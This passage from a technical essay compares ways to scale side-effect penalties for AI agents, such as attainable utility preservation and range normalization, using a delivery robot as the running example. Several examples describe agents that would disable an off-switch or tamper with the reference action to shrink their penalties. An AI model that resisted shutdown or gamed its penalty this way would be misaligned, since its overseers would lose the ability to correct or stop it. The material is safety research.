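4. It adds up the penalties for all the actions, divides by N times the impact unit, and subtracts the result from the plan's task utility.

The plan's score is therefore

task utility − (sum of penalties) / (N × impact unit),

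where N is a budget that the designer chooses. Penalties for past actions remain in the score of any plan that involves further action, so the agent can't clear its account by making a new plan.

Turner thought it nearly impossible for a designer to choose a sensible limit on the raw penalty. A penalty of 0.003 could be large or small, depending on the auxiliary goals and how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent looks further ahead, both the penalty for its action and the penalty for making a paperclip, the reference action, change, but the ratio between them should change less than either penalty does.

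In one of Turner's examples, an agent's task is to paint a square by knocking over a bucket. It could also enter a closet through a one-way door. The four auxiliary goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it, each with a weight of 1/4. Painting makes one of these goals unattainable, so the penalty is 1/4. With an impact unit of 0.5 and a budget of 1, the scaled penalty is 1/2, the score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the agent paints the square. Entering the closet rules out two goals and doesn't accomplish the task, so it scores −1. If the impact unit were 0.2, painting would score 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and the agent would do nothing.

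The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the reference action. In case the paperclip device turned out to have an unusually large effect, Turner suggested taking the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar actions. The agent would repeat this at every step and use the smallest nonzero value it had calculated so far. The unit can be smaller than the impact of making a paperclip, since that only makes the agent more cautious, but it must not be larger.

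An agent could also try to shrink its penalties by making the reference action more harmful, which increases the unit they are divided by. Turner's rule gave a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit.

### What the budget measures

The penalty of 1.01 works as a ban because no plan can gain more than 1 in task utility. Each reference impact lowers a plan's score by 1/N, so N is the number of reference impacts that would cancel the gain from moving from complete failure to complete success. If N is 100, the agent will accept the impact of up to 100 paperclips to complete the task, or up to 50 to raise its utility by 0.5. It never takes an action with an impact of more than 100 units, because doing nothing would score higher.

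In another of Turner's examples, an agent thinks there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off, but it can disable the switch. Its three auxiliary goals are to stand on three different squares, which it can't do once it is off. Disabling the switch raises all three attainable utilities from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, so the penalty is 0.95. With a unit of 0.5 and a budget of 1, the scaled penalty is 1.9, and the agent leaves the switch alone whatever its task is. With a budget of 3, the scaled penalty would be about 0.63, and an agent that had to stay on to complete its task could score higher by disabling the switch. Turner advised starting with a small budget and raising it slowly, stopping as soon as the agent becomes useful.

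Like the delivery robot's step penalty, the budget depends on how finely a programmer divides time. If the programmer splits one action into ten smaller ones, the ten penalties add up to at least the original penalty and can exceed it. The reference action is still a single action, so the agent may be able to do less with the same N.

### The scaled penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2020, turned the idea into a reward that an agent can learn from at each step:

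task reward − λ × penalty / scale.

The penalty is the sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| over the auxiliary rewards, where Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility of the i-th auxiliary reward after action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The designer can divide this sum by the penalty for a mild reference action, as in the 2018 version, and λ then takes the place of 1/N. Alternatively, the designer can divide it by the sum of Q_i(s, ∅), the total attainable utility after doing nothing, which requires all the auxiliary rewards to be positive. With this second denominator, a ratio of 0.1 means that the agent has changed its attainable utilities by a tenth of their total.

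Turner and colleagues introduced the denominator because the size of the auxiliary values is arbitrary. They proved two results about positive affine transformations of the rewards.

First, suppose a programmer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by c and adds b to each at every step. In a task that never ends, each Q_i becomes cQ_i + b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The constant cancels when we subtract one attainable utility from another, so the penalty grows by a factor of c. The penalty for a reference action grows by the same factor, so the ratio of the two doesn't change.

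If the denominator is the total attainable utility, multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same factor still cancels out, but adding a constant doesn't, because the denominator contains no subtraction. With a discount factor of 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 250 to each Q_i in the denominator. If the rewards were originally between 0 and 1, no Q_i could exceed 250, so the addition at least doubles the denominator and at least halves the penalty, even though the auxiliary goals haven't changed.

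The second result is that if a programmer multiplies the task reward by c, the optimal policy stays the same only if λ is also multiplied by c. The denominator gives the penalty a unit but doesn't connect that unit to the task. Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong, but λ must also double when every task reward doubles, which doesn't make the reward more likely to be wrong. Like a caring weight, λ combines an attitude with a conversion between units.

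### Tests in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grids, each with one possible side effect. At each step the agent could move in one of four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent received 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 points from its performance score, but not from the reward it received.

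By default, λ was 0.67 and the agent had 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The denominator was the total attainable utility. One version of the agent learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and compared each action with a single step of inaction. Another had a perfect model of the grid and compared outcomes nine steps ahead. The experiments also included relative reachability, a method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach.

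| Side effect to avoid | Task reward only | Trial and error | Planning ahead | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
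| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The trial-and-error agent fails the off-switch test because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose its only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, which is worth 249 points. The measured penalty is therefore 1 point, although the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have taken away all 250. The planning agent compares nine steps of inaction with one step of disabling followed by inaction, so its penalty reflects the full effect.

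In other variants, the agent's behavior depended on the baseline. When the penalty measured the difference between each outcome and what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the conveyor belt to be destroyed, because an intact vase would have kept adding to the penalty. When the penalty measured the difference from the starting state, the agent stopped the pallet, because the pallet's ordinary movement counted as a change. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

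Random auxiliary rewards worked surprisingly well, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that a change that makes one goal harder usually makes many others harder too. But every auxiliary reward in these tests came from the same range, between 0 and 1, so none could dominate the sum because of its units. Bystanders' value functions would not share a range, so combining them would be harder.

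### The effect of penalty strength

In the crate test, the side effect returned when λ was low. When λ was above 1, the trial-and-error agent never reached the goal, although the auxiliary rewards were random and the grids differed.

This limit follows from the denominator. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more auxiliary reward, and every attainable utility falls to zero. The penalty for the final step is the sum of |0 − Q_i(s, ∅)|, which equals the denominator, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. When λ exceeds 1, this is negative, and the agent does better by doing nothing, which has no penalty. At the default of 0.67, the agent receives 0.33 points for reaching the goal, and going there is worthwhile only if the penalties along the way total less than that.

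If the experimenters had given 2 points for reaching the goal, the agent would have received 2 − λ, and the limit on λ would have been 2. An agent with λ = 1.5 would never finish under the original reward but could finish under the doubled one, even though the task is the same. So the limit is 1 only because the experimenters made the task worth 1 point.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a similar penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent can destroy fragile patterns of cells. The penalty averaged the changes over the auxiliary rewards and had no denominator. The default setup had a single auxiliary reward, produced by a neural network that compressed the agent's view of the game into one number. During training, λ rose gradually to 0.1. In one set of tests, this agent earned 98% of an ordinary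 agent's reward and caused just over half its side effects. With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Without a denominator, λ also has to convert the network's arbitrary units into points, so we can't tell from the two values of λ alone whether 0.1 in this game is a weaker penalty than 0.67 in the grids.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that λ must often convert units as well as set the strength of the penalty. They partly exempt attainable utility preservation because its penalty already measures utility. But the limit that moves from 1 to 2 shows that λ must still convert units there.

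Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, suggests this to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an idle agent to a dangerous one.

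Suppose an agent has a careful plan with a task reward of 0.9 and a scaled penalty of 1.3, and a careless plan with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.45. The careful plan is better than doing nothing when λ is below about 0.69, but the careless plan is better than both when λ is below about 0.67. A designer who lowers λ by 0.1 at a time finds that the agent does nothing at 0.7 and chooses the careless plan at 0.6.

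Turner earlier worked out when this kind of tuning is safe. Suppose that task utility lies between 0 and 1, that some acceptable plan achieves at least 0.3, and that every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of that plan. If the acceptable plan has a scaled impact of 1, it is better than doing nothing once λ is below 0.3. A catastrophe then has an impact of at least 10 and can gain at most 1 point of utility, so it can't be better than doing nothing until λ is below 0.1. The designer can therefore lower λ from 0.3, where the agent first becomes useful, to 0.1 before a catastrophe becomes attractive. The impacts of my careful and careless plans differ by only about a tenth, which leaves almost no margin for lowering λ safely.

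This calculation gives a relative margin but no safe starting point. Turner returned to the reference action to set one, proposing to start with an allowance of one paperclip and raise it by one at a time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) drops the denominator and lets the system adjust λ as it runs, until the rate of bad outcomes matches a chosen target.

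### Several bystanders

Now let the auxiliary values be bystanders' value functions. For each action, we add up the changes in every bystander's welfare and divide by the total change that a reference action would cause. If all the value functions come from the same estimation method, a change in that method's units cancels out, but rescaling only one bystander's value function does not.

In the previous section's example of a street with two residents, the first loses 20 points if the robot passes under the window, and the second loses 6 if it goes around the block. Suppose that ringing a resident's doorbell would lower that resident's welfare by 2 points, and that the reference action is to ring both doorbells. The table gives the scaled penalty for each route, before and after we multiply the second resident's numbers by ten. The last column divides each resident's loss by their own loss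 from the doorbell.

| Route | Summed, original figures | Summed, second resident times ten | Person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the first window | 20/4 = 5 | 20/22 ≈ 0.9 | 20/2 = 10 |
| Around the block | 6/4 = 1.5 | 60/22 ≈ 2.7 | 6/2 = 60/20 = 3 |

With the summed version, the direct route has the larger penalty before the change and the detour has the larger penalty after it, even though neither resident's preferences have changed. Dividing person by person gives penalties of 10 and 3 in both cases. This makes the penalty invariant to rescaling for each bystander separately, a property the caring weight lacked.

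The two versions also differ in how the penalty depends on the number of people affected. Suppose the robot wakes fifty residents, who lose 20 points each, and the reference action rings all fifty doorbells, which takes 2 points from each resident. The summed version gives 1,000/100 = 10, the same as for a single resident. If the reference action rings only one doorbell, the summed version gives 1,000/2 = 500. Dividing person by person and then adding also gives 50 × 10 = 500. So in the summed version, the designer's choice of how many people the reference action reaches determines how much the penalty grows with the number of people affected.

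However, dividing person by person treats one ring of the doorbell as an equal loss for everyone, which it may not be. If it isn't, the more someone suffers from the reference action, the less their other losses count. Suppose we could compare two neighbours directly, and a broken night is equally bad for both, at 20 points. A heavy sleeper loses 2 points from the doorbell, while a light sleeper loses 10 because they lie awake for hours. The heavy sleeper's broken night then counts as ten rings and the light sleeper's as two, so a robot that has to pass one of their windows will pass the light sleeper's.

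A designer could look for a reference action that affects people more equally, but recognizing one requires an interpersonal comparison of utility. The scheme reduces such comparisons to one question about a small, familiar event, which people may find easier to answer than a question about points on two abstract scales.

### Units that shrink or grow

Dividing by a small number is risky because a slight error in the denominator greatly changes the result. Turner acknowledged this risk but thought it acceptable here, because the impact unit should rise and fall with the impacts it measures, and because a unit that is too small makes the penalties too large, so the agent does less, which is the safer mistake. When the unit is exactly zero, every action except doing nothing gets the penalty of 1.01. The agent can report this, and people can then take it offline.

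Using the smallest value ever calculated makes this caution permanent. If the agent once underestimates the impact of a paperclip by a factor of a thousand, its budget is a thousand times smaller from then on. That may be acceptable when testing a dangerous system, but a delivery company's robots would soon be idle.

A related objection is that the reference action may carry an unusually low risk of shutdown. People know about the paperclip device and accept it, but almost anything else the agent does could make them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Since shutdown removes all attainable utility, a one-percentage-point increase in that risk can add up to 0.01 to the penalty. With an impact unit of 0.0001, this is up to 100 units, so an otherwise trivial action might exhaust the agent's budget. Turner regarded this sensitivity as an advantage because it discourages actions that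 people might disapprove of, but it also makes it harder for the agent to do anything useful.

With bystanders, a small denominator gives one person a very large weight. If a doorbell ring lowers a hard-of-hearing resident's welfare by only 0.02 points, a blocked wheelchair ramp that lowers it by 5 points counts as 250 rings. If the resident can't hear the doorbell at all, the ratio is undefined. Refusing to act whenever anyone's unit is zero would stop the robot on any street with a deaf resident or an empty house, and leaving those people out would remove the penalty for harming them.

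Using the total attainable utility as the denominator has the opposite weakness. As an agent becomes more powerful, it can attain more of every goal, so the denominator grows and the same change counts for less. A change of 10 points is a tenth of a total of 100 but a hundredth of a total of 1,000. Turner later proposed replacing this denominator with the disadvantage of inaction, which is how much the agent would lose by idling for one step instead of pursuing the auxiliary goal.

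The agent's own actions can also increase the unit. Suppose a robot tampers with the resident's doorbell so that one ring lasts a full minute and lowers the resident's welfare by 8 points instead of 2. A broken night then counts as 2.5 rings instead of ten. The penalty of 1.01 deters the tampering only if the robot foresees this effect. Using the smallest past value as the unit protects the resident even if the robot doesn't foresee it, because the unit stays at 2.

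But the world can also change without any tampering. If the resident has a baby and every noise becomes four times as bad, the penalty for a ring rises to 8 points and the penalty for a broken night to 80. Dividing by the current value of a ring still makes a broken night equal to ten rings, but dividing by the old value of 2 makes it equal to forty. Using the old value therefore makes the robot more careful around the resident than the ratio alone would require, which the resident may find acceptable.

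### The delivery robot

Let the reference harm in the delivery example be one ring of the doorbell, which lowers the resident's welfare by 2 points. If the robot does nothing, the resident has a quiet night, worth zero. Passing under the window then has an impact of ten rings, the detour has none, and carrying up the parcel has an impact of 5/2, or 2.5 rings. Let p be the number of task points that the robot will give up to avoid one ring. The three options score as follows:

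| Option | Impact in rings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under the window | 10 | −10 − 10p |
| Go around the block | 0 | −14 |
| Go around, carry up the parcel | 2.5 | −64 − 2.5p |

The robot takes the detour when p is above 0.4. It never carries up the parcel, because the absolute value counts a favour as a disturbance. Taking the absolute value makes sense for an agent that might misjudge what counts as a favour, but not as a measure of how much the robot cares. If we keep the sign of the resident's gains and losses, the last option scores −64 + 2.5p, and the robot carries up the parcel when p is above 20.

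Multiplying the resident's figures by ten raises the losses from the doorbell and the broken night to 20 and 200, but the impact is still ten rings, so the switching points stay at 0.4 and 20. If a regulator required delivery robots to walk at least one step to spare someone a ring, a manufacturer could not evade the rule by dividing the residents' numbers by a hundred. It could do so by programming shorter steps, because splitting each step into ten still makes the switching points ten times higher.

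The 2018 version puts task utility between 0 and 1, which appears to solve this too, but the designer still has to decide what counts as 0. Suppose that the direct route is worth 1, and that failing to deliver is as bad as losing 110 points. The range is then 100 points, and the detour is worth 0.96. With a budget of N rings, the direct route scores 1 − 10/N, so the robot takes the detour when N is below 250 but goes under the window when N is 500.

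If the designer instead considers an undelivered package much worse, equal to losing 1,010 points, the range becomes 1,000 points and the detour is worth 0.996. With the same budget of 500, the direct route still scores 0.98, so the robot takes the detour. Rating failure as worse has made the robot act more considerately, because the whole task is still worth 500 rings and the four extra steps are now a smaller part of it. The budget has a definite meaning only once the designer has fixed the task's best and worst outcomes, and fixing them is itself a form of normalization.

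## Setting each party's worst outcome to zero and best to one

Range normalization, also known as the zero-one rule, fixes a best and a worst outcome for every party, not just for the task. It takes a party's lowest and highest values from a list of options and replaces each value u with

(u − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The party's worst option then scores 0 and its best scores 1. Multiplying the party's figures by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the scores, because the constant cancels in both subtractions and the factor cancels in the division.

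In the delivery example, the task rewards run from −64 to −10, a range of 54 points, and the resident's figures run from −20 to 5, a range of 25.

| Option | Task score | Resident's score | Sum at weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under the window | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go around the block | 0.926 | 0.8 | 1.646 |
| Go around, carry up the parcel | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The robot takes the detour at weights above about 0.093 and carries up the parcel at weights above about 4.6. Multiplying the resident's figures by ten doesn't change these thresholds. Splitting each step into ten, which made the doorbell scheme fail, doesn't change them either.

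Range normalization also stops anyone from drowning out the others by reporting enormous utilities, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out. If a resident claims to lose 2,000 points from a broken night instead of 20, the score for a quiet night rises from 0.8 to 0.9975. Claiming a loss a hundred times larger makes the broken night count for only about a quarter more.

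### Relative utilitarianism

The best-known defence of this scale comes from economics. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that a certain set of axioms for combining people's preferences over gambles permits only one rule. That rule sets each person's utility to 0 at their worst outcome and 1 at their best, then adds the results with equal weights.

Dhillon and Mertens started from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for ranking options collectively can satisfy a short list of modest conditions. One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the choice among the available options not depend on information about other options. They mainly removed the part of this condition that prevents the collective ranking from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. The strength of a preference can only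 be judged by comparison with other options, so a rule that uses it has to take those options into account.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, gave a simpler proof. They imagine a planner who chooses for everyone, and they assume that the planner and all the people obey the expected-utility axioms. They then add four more:

- **Pareto:** if everybody likes one gamble at least as much as another and somebody prefers it, the planner prefers it too.
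- **Separability:** the rate at which the planner trades one person's interests against another's depends only on those two people's preferences.
- **Invariance:** an option is redundant if each person regards it as equivalent to some gamble among the other options. The planner's trade-offs don't change if people change their minds about which gamble that is.
- **Anonymity:** the planner treats everyone alike.

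With the Pareto axiom, Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. The planner could give almost no weight to someone for having bad taste, or extra weight to someone whose preferences differ from everyone else's. Separability rules out the extra weight, because it depends on what the rest of the group prefers. If there are enough options, invariance rules out the penalty for bad taste, because each person's weight can't depend on what that person wants. Anonymity then makes the weights equal.

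Dhillon and Mertens use a weak monotonicity axiom and a continuity axiom instead of separability. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences. Dhillon's earlier paper, *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (1995), relied on an "extended Pareto" axiom, which requires that combining the preferences of subgroups and then combining the results give the same answer as combining everyone's preferences at once. Börgers and Choo found errors in the version Dhillon published in 1998 and don't know whether anyone can repair its main result.

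A proof in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) helps show why the weights are equal. For two people, Ann and Bob, it begins with two artificial options, E and F. E is best for Ann and worst for Bob, and F is the reverse. Suppose the planner prefers E. If Ann and Bob swap preferences, anonymity implies that the planner still prefers E. Now swap the names of the options. This restores the original situation, except that the planner prefers F, which is a contradiction. The planner must therefore be indifferent between E and F, so Ann's move from worst to best counts exactly as much as Bob's.

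Peitler and Schlag then add the real options. For each person, every real option is as good as some gamble between E and F. Under another of their axioms, adding such an option can't change the planner's view of E and F. The equal weights therefore apply to the real options too, and still apply after the artificial options E and F are removed.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by defining strength of preference as a change in the chance of one's best outcome. The resident is indifferent between a quiet night and a gamble with an 80% chance of the parcel and a 20% chance of a broken night, so the preference for a quiet night over a broken one has a strength of 0.8. Their impartiality axiom requires the planner to be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences and everyone else is indifferent.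 The common unit is each person's move from their worst outcome to their best. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* also derives relative utilitarianism from a choice of unit.

These theorems concern people, and anonymity is much less plausible when one of the parties is a delivery. The proofs don't show that the difference between a ten-step and a sixty-four-step route should get the same range as the difference between a resident's best and worst nights. A designer can normalize both and then choose a caring weight, but a weight of 1 is impartial only if the two differences matter equally.

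### An option nobody chose

Suppose a neighbour takes the resident's parcel inside before the robot sets off. With a weight of 0.9 on the resident's score, the robot wouldn't have carried the parcel up anyway, but losing that option leaves only the two routes to set the scales. The direct route now scores 1 for the task and 0 for the resident, and the detour scores 0 for the task and 1 for the resident. With the weight still at 0.9, the direct route totals 1 and the detour 0.9, so the robot takes the direct route under the window.

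Under range normalization, the conversion factor k is the task's range divided by the resident's. Without the parcel, k falls from 54/25, or 2.16 task points per resident point, to 4/20, or 0.2. Removing an unwanted option has therefore reduced the influence of the resident's welfare by about nine tenths.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces a version of this objection to Arrow, who noted in 1951 that adding or deleting dominated options can change the result. An option is dominated if another option is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose the robot could also break down the resident's door, which takes ten steps and lowers the resident's welfare by 2,000 points. Passing under the window takes the same number of steps and does less harm, so there is never a reason to break the door. But listing that option stretches the resident's range to 2,005 points, which makes the robot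 less careful about smaller harms. It now wakes the resident at any weight below about 7.4 instead of 0.093.

Raising the value of a party's best outcome can have the same effect. If the parcel were worth 480 points to the resident instead of 5, a quiet night would score only 0.04. At a weight of 0.9, the three options would total 1, 0.962 and 0.9, so making the parcel more valuable to the resident would lead the robot to wake them and leave the parcel by the door.

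One reply is that fairness may depend on which options are available. Peitler and Schlag argue this using an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest takes an apple if there are two in the basket but leaves the last one. The argument may hold for wage bargaining, where each side's best attainable deal is part of the dispute, but it's hard to see why the resident's claim to sleep should depend on the parcel.

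The other reply is to take the range over a larger, fixed set of options. Peitler and Schlag prove a theorem for each approach. Under their axioms, if preferences about unavailable options must not matter, the planner normalizes over the available ones. If instead removing an option must never change the ranking of the rest, the planner normalizes over all possible options, available or not.

Even under the rule based on available options, some options can be removed without changing the other scores. The detour in the original list is one of them, because each party regards it as equivalent to a gamble between the extremes. Removing the parcel would change the scores because it is one of those extremes. Variance normalization relies less on any single option because it divides by the spread of a party's values instead of the gap between the highest and lowest.

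### Two options always tie

When there are only two options and the two parties prefer different ones, each party gives its preferred option a 1 and the other a 0. If the bystander's score is multiplied by a weight w, the option that is better for the task totals 1 and the option that is better for the bystander totals w. The two options tie when w is 1, regardless of how large the harm to the bystander is.

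If passing under the window broke the resident's leg, a loss of 5,000 points, a robot that gives the resident's welfare a weight of 0.9 would still do it to save four steps. A robot with a weight of 1.1 would go around, but it would also walk a thousand extra steps to spare the resident a loss of 0.01 points. Many of a robot's decisions have only two options, such as entering a room or waiting outside, and a robot that normalizes each decision separately would treat a nuisance to a bystander the same as an injury.

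The axioms differ in how well they support a tie between two options when two people have opposite preferences. Peitler and Schlag note that Dhillon and Mertens don't cover people with directly opposed preferences. Börgers and Choo point out that, with two people and two options, a planner who is indifferent reveals equal weights, but one who prefers either option reveals no exchange rate, because there are no other options to trade off. Their theorem applies only to groups of at least three people with more than six times as many options as people. Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom does lead to the tie, since both strengths of preference equal 1.

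With more people and only two options, the rule becomes a majority vote. Peitler and Schlag give an example by the economist David Pearce, in which a planner chooses between x and y for five kindergarten children. Under x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the range covers only x and y, one extra toy counts as much as a life, and the rule picks x by four to one.

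Suppose instead that each of the other children's scales includes that child's death. An extra toy then moves a child only a tiny part of the way from the worst outcome to the best, say 0.001. The four toys together add 0.004, while the cure adds almost 1. The planner now chooses the cure because every child's worst outcome is comparably bad.

### Trivial and grave stakes

A larger set of outcomes helps when each person could face the same kinds of gain and loss, but not when one party's whole range matters less than another's. In an online discussion of Hausman's article on interpersonal comparisons, one participant objected that, under the rule, a bacterium's move from its worst to its best state is as good as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense. That may answer the objection about bacteria, but a person who would be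 mildly pleased by anything and a person capable of great suffering both have preferences, and the rule gives them the same range.

Karni and Weymark accept this consequence. Their rule treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought the assumption of equal capacity rested on ethical principle rather than scientific evidence. The assumption may be reasonable for a government that can't look into its citizens' minds and doesn't want to favour those who claim to feel more. It is harder to extend to a robot's task, which has no capacity for well-being.

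Equal ranges can also reverse a familiar economic judgment. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist with two groups of customers and compare the groups' surplus, the value of their purchases to them beyond the price. The group with the higher surplus is less sensitive to price.

| Pricing | Price-sensitive group | High-surplus group | Total surplus | Normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
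| One price for both | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 and 0.33 |

Adding the groups' surpluses in dollars favours a single price. Peitler and Schlag instead divide each group's surplus by what it would gain if the monopolist sold at cost, which is $40,000 for the price-sensitive group and $245,000 for the other. If the groups are equally large, the normalized total favours separate prices. A dollar of surplus counts about six times as much in the price-sensitive group because that group has less to gain. This could correct an injustice or create one, depending on whether the group has less to gain because its members are poor or because they don't much care for the product.

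As with the doorbell, a very small denominator causes trouble. Peitler and Schlag avoid dividing by zero by giving someone who is indifferent among all the options a score of zero throughout, but even the slightest preference still stretches to the full range from zero to one. If an estimation error makes a deaf resident's welfare appear to differ by 0.01 points between two routes, normalization turns that difference into a whole unit, as large as the gap between anyone else's best and worst outcomes. If the estimated difference were exactly zero, the resident would have no influence.

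### Hausman's argument

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defended the zero-one rule in order to attack the view of welfare behind it. According to that view, a person's welfare consists in how far the world matches their preferences, whatever they may feel about it. Hausman argues as follows:

1. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the zero-one rule is the only way to compare it between people.
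2. The rule's comparisons are ethically unacceptable.
3. A conception of welfare that doesn't permit acceptable comparisons is untenable.

It follows that welfare isn't the satisfaction of preferences.

Most of the argument is for the first premise. If utility only records where an outcome lies in someone's ranking, two people at the bottom of their rankings are equally well off, because neither has any preference satisfied. One could be lower still only if utility measured some further good, and on this view there isn't one. The same reasoning applies at the top. In between, we can't tell from the rankings alone whose position is higher, because a ranking contains no distances. Preferences over gambles supply distances, but these help only if the scale has a top and a bottom, since on an unbounded scale everyone is infinitely far from both ends.

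The argument doesn't depend on fairness, so the objection that equal ranges are unfair can't refute the first premise, though it does support the second. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*, imagines two people who each have what they would choose above all else, though one is depressed and the other is happy. The zero-to-one rule counts them as equally well off, so anyone who accepts it must treat the depression as irrelevant.

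Weintraub (1996), in a reply to Hausman, rejects the arguments for the first premise and argues that the third, if correct, would undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. The second objection seems more troublesome, since preferences aren't the only thing that is hard to compare between people. List (2002) notes in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that Hausman endorses the scale from 0 to 1 only for preference satisfaction, which Hausman doesn't consider the morally relevant notion that utilitarian economics needs.

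Hausman's argument is of little use to a robot's designer. His range covers everything a person has conceived of, and he explicitly distinguishes it from the best and worst feasible options in a decision. His argument therefore doesn't support normalizing over three delivery routes. Even with the wider range, the result measures how fully the resident's preferences are satisfied, which Hausman concludes is not the same as how well the resident is doing.

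### The cost of including every conceivable outcome

If the range covers every conceivable outcome, the problem of the missing parcel goes away, because an outcome is still conceivable after a neighbour has made it unavailable. But the designer then has to estimate the best and worst conceivable outcomes, for which there is the least evidence. The resident's habits may show how much they dislike noise, but very little about how a night of broken sleep compares with years of agony.

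Suppose the designer assigns −1,000 points to the worst conceivable delivery, in which both the robot and the package are lost. The task then has a range of 990 points, and the detour lowers its score by 4/990, or about 0.004. If the resident's range from agony to bliss is 100,000 points, a broken night lowers the resident's score by 0.0002. The robot then takes the detour only if the resident's score has more than about 20 times the weight of the task's. If the designer imagines a worse agony and widens the resident's range to a million points, that threshold rises to about 202, so the robot's behavior on an ordinary street depends on a number no one has measured.

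The task may have no worst outcome, because a robot that never reaches its destination keeps losing points. Discounting future losses would limit the total, but then the discount factor would determine the range between the worst and best outcomes.

Hausman acknowledges that his method has an awkward consequence for people, too. Someone who can imagine great bliss is further from the top of their scale, so they count as worse off than someone with the same life and a poorer imagination. Someone who is good at imagining misery counts as better off. Hausman regards this as an objection to the preference view, not to his method of comparison, but a designer who uses the method will still get these results.

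A designer could choose a narrower set of "relevant" outcomes, such as everything that might reasonably happen on a delivery. Peitler and Schlag criticize an earlier theory by Yves Sprumont for leaving this choice to the planner, who could justify nearly any decision by picking the set to suit it. Their own theorem uses all the possible options, but someone still has to decide which options are possible. In the monopoly example, they count only outcomes that could arise from prices at or above cost. If selling below cost were also possible, both ranges would change. *Quantifying Inefficiency* mentions an alternative to using the extremes, in which Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber scale utilities so that a little more income is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line.

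### Chances of reaching a goal

Suppose a resident cares only about whether they sleep through the night. If we score waking as 0 and sleeping through as 1, an action's expected score is the probability that the resident sleeps through, which already runs from 0 to 1. As in the mail-room test, multiplying the resident's utility by ten doesn't affect this scale.

Success probabilities are a form of range normalization in which zero is certain failure and one is certain success, whether or not any available action achieves either. Suppose the resident has a 30% chance of sleeping through if the robot passes under the window and a 95% chance if it goes around, while the robot has a 99% chance of delivering on time by the direct route and a 97% chance by the detour. With a weight of 1 on the resident's chance, the direct route scores 0.99 + 0.30 = 1.29 and the detour scores 0.97 + 0.95 = 1.92.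 Although there are only two options, they no longer tie, because the detour lowers the chance of on-time delivery by 2 percentage points and raises the resident's chance of sleeping through by 65. The robot takes the detour at any weight above about 0.03, and the scores and the choice stay the same if a neighbour removes the parcel.

Research on side effects has used this idea before. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna explained that relative reachability can score each state as 1 if the agent can still reach it and 0 if not. It can also use a discounted score of γ^n, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps needed to reach the state. The discounted version penalizes an agent for breaking a vase even if someone could later mend it. Both versions stay between 0 and 1, but the discounted one depends on the time scale. A state 50 steps away scores about 0.61 with a discount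 factor of 0.99 and about 0.005 with a factor of 0.9.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues extended the idea from states to future tasks. Their agent earns an extra reward for staying able to complete tasks it might receive later, and reaching a task's goal is worth 1. Like the penalty that passed the pallet test, this reward uses doing nothing as its baseline, so it gives the agent no reason to interfere with events it didn't cause.

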